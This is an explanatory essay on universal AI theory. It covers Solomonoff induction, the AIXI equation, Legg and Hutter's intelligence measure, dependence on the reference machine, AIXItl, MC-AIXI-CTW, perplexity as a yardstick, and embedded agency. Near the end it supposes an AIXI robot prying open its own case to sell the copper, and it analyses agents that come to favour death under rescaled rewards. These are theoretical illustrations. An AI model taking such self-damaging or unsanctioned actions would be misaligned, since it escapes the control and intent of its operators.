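where *x*∗ means any output that starts with *x*. One can picture someone tossing a fair coin to choose each bit of the program. A particular 10-bit program then has one chance in 1,024 of turning up, and a 20-bit program about one in a million. *M*(*x*) is the chance that the resulting output starts with *x*. To get the probability that the next bit is 0, divide the weight of *x* followed by 0 by the weight of *x*.

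Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of the digits 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, which could be the start of either π or 355/113. Both continue with a 2, and then π has a 6 where the fraction has a 9. Suppose the shortest program for the fraction is three bits shorter than the one for π. The fraction's program then starts with eight times as much weight, but its weight drops to zero if a 6 follows the 2.

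Solomonoff proved that this method learns quickly. Suppose that the data come from a process *μ* whose probabilities a program can compute, such as a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Then

Σ<sub>*n*</sub> **E**[(*M*(0 | *x*<sub>&lt;*n*</sub>) − *μ*(0 | *x*<sub>&lt;*n*</sub>))<sup>2</sup>] ≤ *K*(*μ*) · (ln 2)/2

The left side takes the difference between Solomonoff's probability that bit number *n* is 0, given the earlier bits *x*<sub>&lt;*n*</sub>, and the true probability. It squares this difference, averages it over the sequences that *μ* might produce, and adds up the averages for every *n*. For a process with a complexity of 1,000 bits, the total is at most 347. The expected number of predictions that are off by more than 0.1 in the whole infinite sequence is therefore less than 35,000.

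This is because *M* includes *μ* with a weight of about 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup>, so *M* gives any sequence of observations at least about that fraction of the probability that *μ* gives it. Bad predictions lower *M*'s probability relative to *μ*'s, but the total drop is limited to about *K*(*μ*) bits, so *M* can't make too many of them.

A different reference machine adds at most a constant to *K*(*μ*), so it adds only a limited number of errors. For some machines, though, that number could be larger than a person could observe in a lifetime.

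### Planning for expected reward

Unlike a predictor, which only observes, an agent has to consider what its actions will lead to. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a playground slide. In cycle *k*, resting at the bottom earns a reward of 2<sup>−*k*−4</sup> and climbing earns nothing, but an agent that climbs always slides down in the next cycle and earns 16 times what resting in that cycle would. An agent that considers only its next reward rests forever and earns 1/16 in total, while one that looks two cycles ahead keeps climbing and sliding and earns 1/3.

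An agent that knows the environment's probabilities can plan by a standard method. It starts with the last cycle and finds the best action for every history that could have led there. It then goes back one cycle at a time, assuming that all later actions will be the best ones. This resembles labelling chess positions backwards from the end of the game, except that the agent averages over the environment's possible replies instead of assuming an opponent's best reply.

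An agent that knows the true probabilities *μ* of its environment can, in principle, choose the policy with the highest expected reward. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter's longer account of the theory, extends this to unknown environments. The agent replaces *μ* with *ξ*, a Solomonoff-style weighted mixture of all computable environments, and plans as if *ξ* were the true distribution.

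### The AIXI equation

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the simplest version of AIXI in one line:

*a<sub>k</sub>* := arg max<sub>*a<sub>k</sub>*</sub> Σ<sub>*o<sub>k</sub>r<sub>k</sub>*</sub> … max<sub>*a<sub>m</sub>*</sub> Σ<sub>*o<sub>m</sub>r<sub>m</sub>*</sub> [*r<sub>k</sub>* + … + *r<sub>m</sub>*] Σ<sub>*q* : *U*(*q*, *a*<sub>1</sub>…*a<sub>m</sub>*) = *o*<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>1</sub>…*o<sub>m</sub>r<sub>m</sub>*</sub> 2<sup>−ℓ(*q*)</sup>

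It is easiest to read from right to left:

- *q* is a program that describes a whole environment. The reference machine *U* runs it on the agent's actions *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a<sub>m</sub>*, and prints the observations *o* and rewards *r*.
- 2<sup>−ℓ(*q*)</sup> is the program's weight, which halves with each additional bit of length.
- The condition under the last Σ admits only programs that print exactly these observations and rewards in response to these actions. Programs that contradict what has already happened drop out, and that is how AIXI learns.
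- [*r<sub>k</sub>* + … + *r<sub>m</sub>*] is the total reward from the present cycle *k* to the end of the agent's life.
- Each other Σ averages over what the environment might return in one cycle, and each max picks the agent's best action in one cycle. They alternate because the agent sees each reply before it acts again.
- "arg max" means that the result is the best action itself, rather than the reward it leads to.

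Random environments need no special treatment, because each one is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic programs.

For example, suppose that AIXI can pull one of two levers, and that only two programs fit its history. In both programs, the left lever always gives a reward of 0.5. The right lever gives no reward in the first program, which is 5 bits long, and a reward of 1 in the second, which is 7 bits long. The first program has four times the weight of the second, so AIXI assigns it a probability of 80%.

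With one cycle left, AIXI pulls the left lever, because 0.5 is better than an expected 0.2. With ten cycles left, it can try the right lever once and go back to the left one if it gets no reward. The expected total for this plan is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 9 × 0.5 = 5.6, compared with 5 for staying on the left. AIXI tries the right lever whenever at least five cycles remain. The equation has no separate rule about exploring, and AIXI explores when it expects the information to increase its total reward.

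### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter's measure uses the same ingredients. The universal intelligence of an agent *π* is

Υ(*π*) = Σ<sub>*μ* ∈ *E*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> *V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>*

where *E* is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, and *V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>* is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment *μ*.

The measure ranks simple agents sensibly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because it gets a lot of reward in one fairly complex environment and almost none elsewhere. An agent that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward after which observations would score higher. An agent that remembers the last two steps would score higher still, and one that also plans two steps ahead would score even higher.

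The weights depend on how complex an environment is, not on how hard it is to do well there. An extremely complex environment is easy if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

An agent can also do the intelligent thing and fail. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and points to them one at a time, asking "Yes or No?" You get the note if you say yes, and he keeps it if you say no. By the thirteenth note any intelligent person would say yes, but this time he pulls out a gun and shoots anyone who does. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and survive. The intelligent person still scores higher on Υ, because environments in which such a pattern continues are less complex and so are given more weight.

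AIXI gets the highest possible Υ by construction. An agent's weighted average reward over all environments equals its expected reward in the weighted mixture of those environments. AIXI is defined as the agent that maximises expected reward in that mixture, so it also maximises the weighted average, provided that the measure and the agent use the same reference machine and value future rewards in the same way. The proof doesn't show that the weights are the right ones.

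*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by performance in a wide range of environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. Legg and Hutter need some unequal weights, because equal weights for infinitely many environments wouldn't add up to a finite total, but this doesn't favour the particular weights they chose.

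### How the reference machine can reverse a ranking

Suppose there are only three environments. Two reference machines, *U* and *U*′, can run all three, but for two of the environments, the shortest program on *U* differs in length by one bit from the shortest program on *U*′.

| Environment | Agent A's expected reward | Agent B's expected reward | Complexity on *U* | Complexity on *U*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
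| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 3 | 3 |

On *U*, the three environments have weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Agent A scores 0.9/4 + 0.5/8 + 0.1/8 = 0.300 and agent B scores 0.5/4 + 0.6/8 + 0.6/8 = 0.275, so A is more intelligent. On *U*′, the first two weights are swapped. The same two agents now score 0.250 (A) and 0.2875 (B), so B is more intelligent.

The invariance theorem doesn't prevent this. In Solomonoff's bound, a constant number of extra bits adds only a limited number of errors. In Υ, each extra bit of complexity halves a weight, so *c* bits can change that weight by a factor of 2<sup>*c*</sup>. If each machine can interpret the other with *c* bits, a ranking is guaranteed to be the same on both only when one agent's score is more than 4<sup>*c*</sup> times the other's. Even for a 100-bit interpreter, that factor is about 10<sup>60</sup>.

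### What Hutter proved and what remained

Hutter proved two kinds of optimality for AIXI in 2002 that don't refer to Υ. The first is Pareto optimality, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This sounds like a strong property. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that every agent has it, including one that never does anything:

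1. Take any agent, and any rival that does better somewhere.
2. At some point, the two choose different actions after the same history.
3. There is a computable environment that reproduces this history, then pays 1 forever if the next action is the first agent's choice, and 0 forever if it is not.
4. The rival does worse than the first agent in that environment. So no rival does at least as well everywhere, and the first agent is Pareto optimal.

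Pareto optimality over all computable environments therefore says nothing in AIXI's favour.

The second property is self-optimisation. For some classes of environments, a single policy can eventually do as well in every environment as an agent that knew that environment from the start. Hutter proved that an agent that plans like AIXI, using a mixture over such a class, will also do this. This holds, for example, for a class in which the agent can recover from every mistake, provided that it looks further and further ahead over time.

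The class of all computable environments isn't like this. It includes a world where going left at the first step leads to a reward of 1 forever and going right leads to 0 forever, and another where the rewards are swapped. No agent, however intelligent, can know which of these worlds it is in before its first step, and learning afterwards doesn't help.

Legg and Hutter stated the self-optimisation result more broadly, writing that AIXI converges to optimal performance in any environment where a general agent can do so. This claim turned out to be too strong, because AIXI can fail even in environments where simple learning methods succeed.

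### Priors that stop exploration

Suppose the lever example has a third program, also 7 bits long, in which pulling the right lever stops all reward forever. The three programs then have weights in the ratio 4:1:1. If AIXI has *m* cycles left, trying the right lever now gives an expected total of *m*/2 − 1/3, while staying with the left lever gives *m*/2. AIXI will therefore never pull the right lever, however many cycles remain. It will also never find out whether it was wrong, because the left lever gives a reward of 0.5 in all three programs, so the weights never change.

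If the third program were 10 bits long instead, AIXI would again try the right lever whenever at least five cycles remained. Whether AIXI ever explores here thus depends on a three-bit difference in the length of one program, and that length can depend on the choice of reference machine.

Leike and Hutter prove this in general and call it the dogmatic prior. For any computable policy, there is a reference machine on which AIXI gives a very high weight to a world where departing from that policy ends all reward. AIXI then follows the policy as long as it expects more than some tiny reward *ε* from doing so. If AIXI gets a reward for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, the policy could be one that gets only every third bit right, and AIXI would do worse than random guessing.

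They also describe an indifference prior. On a suitable machine, an agent with a fixed lifetime expects the same rewards whatever it does.

Υ has the same weakness. For some choices of Υ's reference machine, an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as AIXI. If AIXI uses a bad reference machine while Υ uses an ordinary one, AIXI's score can be close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, because it depends on the choice of reference machine.

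Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a good definition of a natural one. Requiring two machines to have short interpreters for each other would not exclude all dogmatic machines. On a dogmatic machine with *ε* = 0.001, an interpreter for the ordinary machine needs only 10 bits. The interpreter in the other direction is also fairly short if the policy is simple, such as doing nothing. Someone would also still have to choose the ordinary machine.

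AIXI is still guaranteed to learn to predict correctly how much reward its own behaviour will bring. If it keeps pulling the left lever, its predictions about that lever will become accurate. AIXI also acts as well as it can given what it believes, so the problem lies in the beliefs it starts with. A human who had been taught since birth that the right lever was fatal might never touch it either.

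### Repairs and their price

The natural fix is to make the agent explore more than AIXI would. Catt reviews three such agents. They differ in what happens to their shortfall, which is the gap between the future reward an agent can expect and the most any agent could expect from the same point.

| Agent | How it explores | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| BayesExp | Adds periods of exploration to AIXI's behaviour | The shortfall, averaged over time, tends to zero |
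| Thompson sampling | Picks an environment at random according to current weights and acts for a while as if it were the true one | The expected shortfall tends to zero |
| Inq | Explores at random, and more often when it expects to learn more | The shortfall itself tends to zero |

Inq has the strongest guarantee, and earlier work had shown that no agent without randomness could have it. In simulated grids of 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 squares, an implementation of Inq outperformed the other agents with such guarantees.

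These guarantees are weaker than they sound, because the shortfall compares the agent with what is possible from its present position. Once an agent enters a trap where no agent can ever earn anything, its shortfall is zero. Exploring enough to satisfy the guarantee can also be very dangerous, because the agent has to keep trying things, including those it has good reason to think are disastrous, to be sure of not missing anything. Catt and colleagues proved that any agent whose shortfall tends to zero in this way will eventually be incapacitated, in effect killed, by its own exploration.

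Their alternative, Mentee, lets a human mentor do the exploring. It asks for help less often over time and eventually performs at least as well as the mentor. In a 10 × 10 grid with traps, it outperformed the agents with the stronger guarantees on average over 20 runs. But it needs a mentor who knows which risks are safe to take, and such a mentor seems hard to provide for an agent far more intelligent than any human.

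Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024), in *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, still call AIXI the "theoretical gold standard" for intelligent behaviour. They also report, in a draft of the opening chapter included in Catt's thesis, that several of AIXI's desirable properties are either trivial or highly dependent on the prior. These statements are compatible, because a standard can be useful for comparison even if people have to agree on it first.

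Later work has mostly extended the theory in other directions:

- AIXI considers only computable environments, and AIXI itself isn't computable, so it can't consider a world that contains another AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops a framework in which agents can reason about worlds that contain themselves and other agents of the same kind.
- *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces the sum of rewards with any continuous utility function, and proves that an optimal policy still exists. This allows a version of AIXI that cares about something other than a reward signal.
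- *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) introduces AIQI, an agent that predicts its future reward directly without modelling the environment. It is the first agent of this type with a proof that it eventually comes within a chosen margin *ε* of optimal behaviour in general environments.

The second and third results show that the theory doesn't depend on one particular way of building an ideal agent. None of the three identifies a natural reference machine.

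*From AGI to ASI*, whose authors include Hutter and Legg, states the claim for AIXI carefully. No other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with the universal weights, although other agents can do better in particular environments. The paper accepts that the choice of machine may matter in practice, and suggests training a predictor on as much data from interesting sources as possible. This seems sensible, because data can correct a poor prior about anything they cover. An agent can even use data collected by someone else to learn what happens when it pulls the right lever.

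### From a definition to a machine

AIXI supports the weakest of the four claims about superintelligence, that one can define a superintelligent agent without contradiction. Anyone who thinks "general intelligence far above ours" is too vague to mean anything has to explain what is wrong with AIXI's equation.

Whether AIXI scores far above humans depends on the reference machine, because almost any behaviour can score near the top on a contrived one. Legg and Hutter don't know how well people would score on a reasonable machine, but they suspect the score might not be very high, because so much of the brain is devoted to processing input from the human senses.

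Pseudorandom generators give a better reason to expect a large gap. These short programs can print bits that look like coin tosses. A person predicting the bits would be right about half the time, however long the test lasted. Solomonoff induction would make only a limited number of mistakes, and AIXI would match it if it maximized only the next reward. Many simple environments are of this kind. But as far as cryptographers know, no machine that anyone could build would predict a good generator's bits noticeably better than the person, so part of AIXI's lead comes from its unlimited computation and may be out of reach.

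Physical possibility is a separate question, because no computer can run AIXI. Hutter describes it as "limit-computable". Roughly, a program can print a series of guesses about AIXI's next action that eventually stops changing, but nobody can tell from the guesses so far whether it has stopped. The physical Church–Turing thesis is the best reason to think that AIXI's computable environments include the real world. But it also implies that no physical system can compute what AIXI does, so if the thesis is true, nobody could build AIXI even with unlimited matter and energy.

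Computable agents can nevertheless come as close to AIXI's score as one likes. Leike and Hutter prove this with a table that lists what AIXI would do in every situation for the first *k* cycles, though nobody knows how to work out the entries. If each reward counts for 5% less than the one before, the first 90 cycles contain 99% of the value, so a table for those cycles would bring an agent within 0.01 of AIXI's score on a scale from 0 to 1. Even if the environment could reply in only two ways, the table would need about 10<sup>27</sup> entries. With a thousand possible replies, it would need far more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe.

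The table therefore doesn't show that physics allows anything close to AIXI. But a machine could be far better than people without coming close to the ideal, as chess programs are at chess. AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, would take far too long to run, so an argument that people could build such a machine has to rely on approximations that need less computation.

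## From the ideal agent to machines that can be run

Hutter introduced AIXItl in the same paper as AIXI. Named for its two limits, *t* and *l*, AIXItl considers only programs that are at most *l* bits long and take at most *t* steps to choose an action. If AIXItl needed little enough computation to run in practice, the paper would show how to build something close to the ideal agent.

### AIXItl step by step

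The programs in AIXI's equation describe possible environments, whereas those in AIXItl are possible agents. In each cycle, each AIXItl program reads the history so far and outputs an action and a rating, which estimates the total reward that following the program from then on would bring.

AIXItl can't simply follow the program with the highest rating. A tiny program that always picks the first action and always outputs a rating of a billion would win every time. Hutter's solution is to admit only programs whose ratings are provably never too high:

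1. Write out every proof up to some maximum length *l<sub>P</sub>* in a formal system. Keep those that prove, for some program, that its rating never exceeds the reward it can expect under AIXI's weighted mixture of environments.
2. Discard every program that has no such proof or is longer than *l* bits.
3. Run each remaining program on the history for *t* steps. If a program hasn't finished by then, set its rating to zero.
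4. Take the action that came with the highest rating.
5. Receive the next observation and reward, and go back to step 3.

The first two steps happen only once. AIXItl can follow a different program in each cycle, so it can use one that is good at openings and then one that is good at endgames.

Hutter's *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* describes AIXItl as superior to any other agent with the same limits on time and length. Hutter adds a condition in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, where the guarantee covers only programs whose ratings have a proof of length *l<sub>P</sub>* or less. This excludes many programs. Nobody knows how to find such a proof for a neural network with billions of weights, unless its ratings are so low that the proof is trivial. A brilliant program that rates every situation at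 zero meets the condition, but AIXItl will hardly ever follow it.

### The price of trying every program

There are about 2<sup>*l*</sup> programs of up to *l* bits, so each cycle takes about *t* · 2<sup>*l*</sup> steps. If *l* is 400 bits, the length of fifty characters of text, 2<sup>*l*</sup> is about 2.6 × 10<sup>120</sup>. Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the whole universe could have performed at most about 10<sup>120</sup> operations since the Big Bang.

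The earlier estimate for the largest training run of 2026 was 10<sup>28</sup> operations. If AIXItl spent that many on a single cycle and gave each program a million steps, it could cover only programs of up to 73 bits, or nine characters.

The search for proofs takes even more computation, on the order of *l<sub>P</sub>*<sup>2</sup> · 2<sup>*l<sub>P</sub>*</sup> steps, or about 10<sup>307</sup> for proofs of 1,000 bits. A proof about a program normally has to contain the program, so *l<sub>P</sub>* is usually larger than *l*.

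Hutter acknowledged this. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* says that the best imaginable result would be an agent that needs only *t* steps per cycle and is at least as intelligent as every program with the same time limit. Such an agent would have ended AI research, but Hutter suspected that none exists. The paper says one can "realistically hope" for an agent that takes *c* · *t* steps for some constant *c*, and for his agent that constant is 2<sup>*l*</sup>.

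Theorists reasonably ignore constants, since a constant doesn't grow with the problem, but this can make a result sound far more practical than it is. The algorithm in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm* searches for proofs that some program solves a given problem within some time, and runs the fastest program found so far. It takes at most about five times as long as the fastest program with such a proof, plus some extra terms, including a constant that covers the time needed to find the proof. Finding it can again take more operations than have occurred in the history of the universe.

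AIXItl is therefore computable, unlike AIXI, but running it would take more computation than our universe allows. This adds nothing to the case that superintelligence is physically possible, let alone technologically possible. But it doesn't count against either, because AIXItl needs so much computation only because it tries every program. A machine that finds good programs in some other way doesn't have to do that much computation, and neither evolution nor machine learning tried every alternative.

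### An approximation that played games

The best-known approximation of AIXI that people have run is MC-AIXI-CTW, which Joel Veness, Hutter and three colleagues described in *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009; published in a journal in 2011). The agent keeps AIXI's overall plan but replaces the two parts that are impossible to run with approximations that need far less computation.

The first part to go is the mixture of all programs. MC-AIXI-CTW instead uses a mixture of trees that predict the next bit from the last few bits, a method called context-tree weighting. The simplest tree ignores the context and treats the data as tosses of one biased coin. After *a* zeros and *b* ones, it gives the next bit a probability of (*b* + ½)/(*a* + *b* + 1) of being a one. A larger tree uses different coins for different contexts, such as one coin for bits that follow a 0 and another for bits that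 follow a 1. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), a shorter paper by four of the same people, gives the rule for combining them:

*P*(*n*) = ½ *KT*(*n*) + ½ *P*(*n*0) · *P*(*n*1)

Here *n* is a context, and *KT*(*n*) is the probability that a single coin assigns to all the bits that have followed *n*. The contexts *n*0 and *n*1 each include one more earlier bit. At the maximum depth *D*, only the term *KT*(*n*) remains.

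Suppose *D* is 1 and eight bits have arrived, each different from the one before. A single coin gives these bits a probability of about 0.1%. Two coins, one for each context, give them 7.5%, which is 70 times as much. The two-coin tree therefore has 70/71 of the weight, and the mixture gives an 89% probability that the ninth bit will differ from the eighth.

This is Solomonoff's idea on a small scale, since every tree consistent with the data contributes and larger trees start with less weight. With contexts of up to ten bits, the mixture covers more than 10<sup>180</sup> trees, far more than the number of programs that made AIXItl infeasible. Updating it still takes little computation, because each new bit changes the numbers at only 11 nodes. The program also adds nodes only when the data require them, so in practice it stores far fewer than a full tree would have.

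Planning is the other impossible part. With four actions and observations of 16 bits, looking just four cycles ahead involves about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> sequences of actions and observations. MC-AIXI-CTW uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates a limited number of possible futures. The search draws the environment's responses at random from the context-tree model, and more often tries actions that have done well so far or that it has rarely tried.

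The same program learned tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker, several mazes, and rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who repeated rock after winning with it. Nobody told it the rules, and in most of these games it came close to the best possible score. It also played a version of Pac-Man in which it could see only part of the maze. It learned to avoid walls and run from ghosts, but it didn't learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, when they are worth points.

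The method works poorly on anything much richer because its contexts always consist of the most recent bits. If a single bit from 20 places back determines what comes next, the tree may have to learn separately about each of 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, contexts. A camera image has millions of bits, and the informative ones are rarely the most recent.

Veness later worked on the DeepMind program, published in 2015, that learned 49 Atari games from screen pixels. It used a neural network instead of a mixture of trees. MuZero, which DeepMind described in 2019, is closer in design to MC-AIXI-CTW because it combines a learned model with Monte Carlo tree search. David Silver worked on both systems. MuZero, whose model is also a neural network, reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi. Researchers got from tic-tac-toe to Go by giving up the mixture of trees, the part of the design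 with a mathematical connection to Solomonoff induction. They kept the overall plan of learning a model and searching with it, which is older than AIXI.

### Compression as a measure of intelligence

Neural networks may be approaching Solomonoff induction even though no one designed them to. Hutter has long argued that measuring how well they compress data is the way to check.

Prediction and compression are essentially the same task. Arithmetic coding stores an outcome in about −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits, where *p* is the probability a predictor assigned to it. An outcome assigned a probability of 50% takes one bit, one assigned 99% takes about a seventieth of a bit, and one assigned 1% takes almost seven bits. A better predictor therefore produces a smaller file. The size of the smallest possible file is the data's Kolmogorov complexity.

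Since AIXI consists of an ideal predictor and a planner, Hutter regards better compression as progress towards intelligence. In 2006 he launched a prize for compressing an extract from Wikipedia. To compress the text as far as possible, a program has to use grammar, facts and even arguments, because these help it predict the next word.

In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang and colleagues tested the idea by using Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights trained mainly on text, to compress pictures and speech. It reduced patches of photographs to 43% of their original size, compared with 59% for the standard image format PNG, and speech recordings to 16%, compared with 30% for the audio format FLAC. This is evidence of generality, since the model had evidently learned patterns while predicting text that also occur in quite different data.

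The comparison leaves out the size of the model. Chinchilla's weights take up about 140 gigabytes, while each test set was one gigabyte, so sending the model along with the compressed file would take far more data than sending the original pictures. Hutter's prize counts the size of the decompression program for this reason, and so does Kolmogorov complexity.

The sender and receiver can avoid transmitting the weights by starting with the same untrained network and training it identically as each piece of data arrives. They then need to transmit only a short training program and the coded data. Blier and Ollivier showed in 2018 that neural networks compress data much better with this method than when the weights are sent. The method also makes them more comparable to Solomonoff induction, which starts with no information about the data and uses extra bits for each prediction error as it learns.

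### OpenAI's measurements

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki made an argument about AI progress that centred on compression. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes the many techniques of modern AI as mostly ways of harnessing something simpler, a compressor trained on a very large amount of data. Pachocki proposed that companies compare their models by perplexity, and published OpenAI's own figures.

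Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains log-perplexity, also called the loss, with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". It does the same for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a test text. The log-perplexity is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, and lower is better.

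overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing major results in mathematics. These correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token. A million tokens of the test data would compress to 179 kilobytes with GPT-3.5 and 137 with the third model.

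Small gains add up over a long text. For a file of 1,000 tokens, the better model's probability for the whole file is about 10<sup>100</sup> times as high. Many tokens in a program are also easy to guess, so an improvement in the average may come from a few hard tokens that require understanding what the program does.

METR, which evaluates AI models, analysed the figures. Its paper, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

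The new rate may not last. gw points out in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, and that its president described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, the steep part of the curve reflects delayed progress and spare computing power arriving together. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the curve's shape could be an artefact of the measurement, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026). The test data are a small sample of OpenAI's own code. The curve is still good evidence that prediction has kept improving, which some people doubted in 2025.

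### What perplexity leaves out

Training a leading model has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for things like solving problems correctly. Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan objected in December 2026 that perplexity measures only the first stage. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool, but compares it with an index of what finished models can do and finds large gaps. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of the figures:

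| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 is the best predictor in the table but comes third in capability. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length before they answer, and this raised their scores by 15 to 22 points over GPT-4o with almost no change in perplexity. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

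The same is true of models whose weights anyone can download. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that among those trained to reason, capability at a fixed perplexity has risen about half as fast as capability at the frontier, with a range from 35% to 75%. Measuring only compression would therefore miss a large part of recent progress.

The measure can even fail completely. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that never uses the letter Z. The model assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

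Kaplan's objection fits Hutter's theory better than it might seem to. AIXI needs a planner as well as a predictor, and perplexity doesn't measure planning. The value of thinking for a long time also doesn't show up in the theory, because Solomonoff induction has unlimited computation. Given the statement of a theorem, it can run through a billion steps of calculation before it predicts the first word of the proof. A language model predicts each word after a fixed, fairly small amount of computation, and it can think longer only by writing down intermediate steps. According to Overfeed.news, Pachocki remarked that such reasoning doesn't lower the perplexity.

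METR's researchers suspect that something like this explains why perplexity broke its trend in 2026 while two broader indices of capability didn't. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), they hypothesize that models differ in how much they gain from producing more output.

Hutter seems to be right that prediction is a large part of intelligence, but he seems to be wrong if he means that compression alone can measure intelligence in machines with limited computation.

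### An agent outside its own world

Even if engineers could approximate both halves of AIXI as closely as they liked, the result might still behave foolishly, because the theory treats the agent as separate from its environment. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game. The player sees the screen and presses buttons, but nothing in the game can change the player's brain. A real machine is more like a character in the game, because it runs on chips that other parts of the world can heat, rewire or switch off. Researchers call this the problem of embedded agency.

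The trouble comes from the AIXI equation, which contains a "max" for every future cycle. This means that the agent expects to choose the best available action in each cycle, whatever has happened before. If a robot controlled by AIXI were thinking of prising open its own case to sell the copper inside, AIXI could represent the possibility that the robot's arm would break, because that is a world in which its actions stop having their usual effects. It couldn't represent the possibility that a damaged processor would make it choose badly while it went on acting.

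AIXI can represent its own death in a limited way. Some programs in its mixture stop producing output, so the probabilities AIXI assigns to what comes next add up to less than 1. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Death then counts as a reward of zero forever. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, AIXI has nothing to gain from dying. But if someone subtracts 1 from every reward, so that they lie between −1 and 0, death becomes the best possible outcome. This is odd, because the two scales rank lives of equal length in the same order.

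The theory also leaves out computation time. In each cycle, the environment stays unchanged until the agent has finished computing, however long that takes. A real agent has limited time to act, for example when a truck is approaching.

### Attempts to put the agent back in

The most direct repair is to treat the agent's actions as something to explain, like everything else that happens. In this version, which Wyeth and Hutter call joint AIXI, each hypothesis is a program that prints the whole history of actions, observations and rewards.

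They prove that this can go wrong even in a very simple environment, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 in each cycle and receives its choice as its reward. There are sequences of actions for which joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the next reward will equal the next action. This happens because a program now gains weight by predicting the actions, even if it is no better at predicting the rewards.

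The failure can be partly fixed. Because some programs stop printing, the probabilities the mixture gives to the possible next bits add up to less than 1. If they are rescaled to add up to exactly 1, joint AIXI eventually learns to predict every deterministic computable environment. Wyeth and Hutter think this probably doesn't extend to environments with randomness, though the question is open. The failure may also be less serious than it looks, because the bad action sequences are uncomputable and the proof assumes that an adversary picks them. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself.

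Joint AIXI also treats its own choices as evidence about the world. When it takes an action, it gives more weight to hypotheses under which it was likely to take that action. An agent that reasons like this might avoid seeing a doctor because people who see doctors tend to be ill.

A more successful approach gives the agent and its environment access to the same "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about the outputs of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. The oracle answers at random when a definite answer would create a paradox, as when a program queries the oracle about its own output and then prints the opposite of the answer. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used the oracle to define a version of AIXI that can consider worlds containing other agents of its own kind, which ordinary AIXI can't.

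Reflective AIXI is also easier to compute than exact AIXI, though only in theory. Its oracle is limit-computable, so one could in principle stop the calculation at any time and use the latest guess. Wyeth and Hutter see this as the outline of a practical approximation. But they also say that reflective AIXI has a serious limitation: it still has unlimited computation, which leaves unclear how such an agent would treat the possibility of improving itself.

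Self-AIXI, from 2023, is uncertain about its own behaviour as well as about the environment. It looks only one action ahead and judges the consequences by predicting what it will do later. People plan in a fairly similar way. For example, someone who knows that they never get up early doesn't book a 6 a.m. train. Self-AIXI's guarantees hold only if its hypotheses about its own behaviour include an optimal policy, and reflective oracles are again one way to ensure this. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops the idea for groups of agents.

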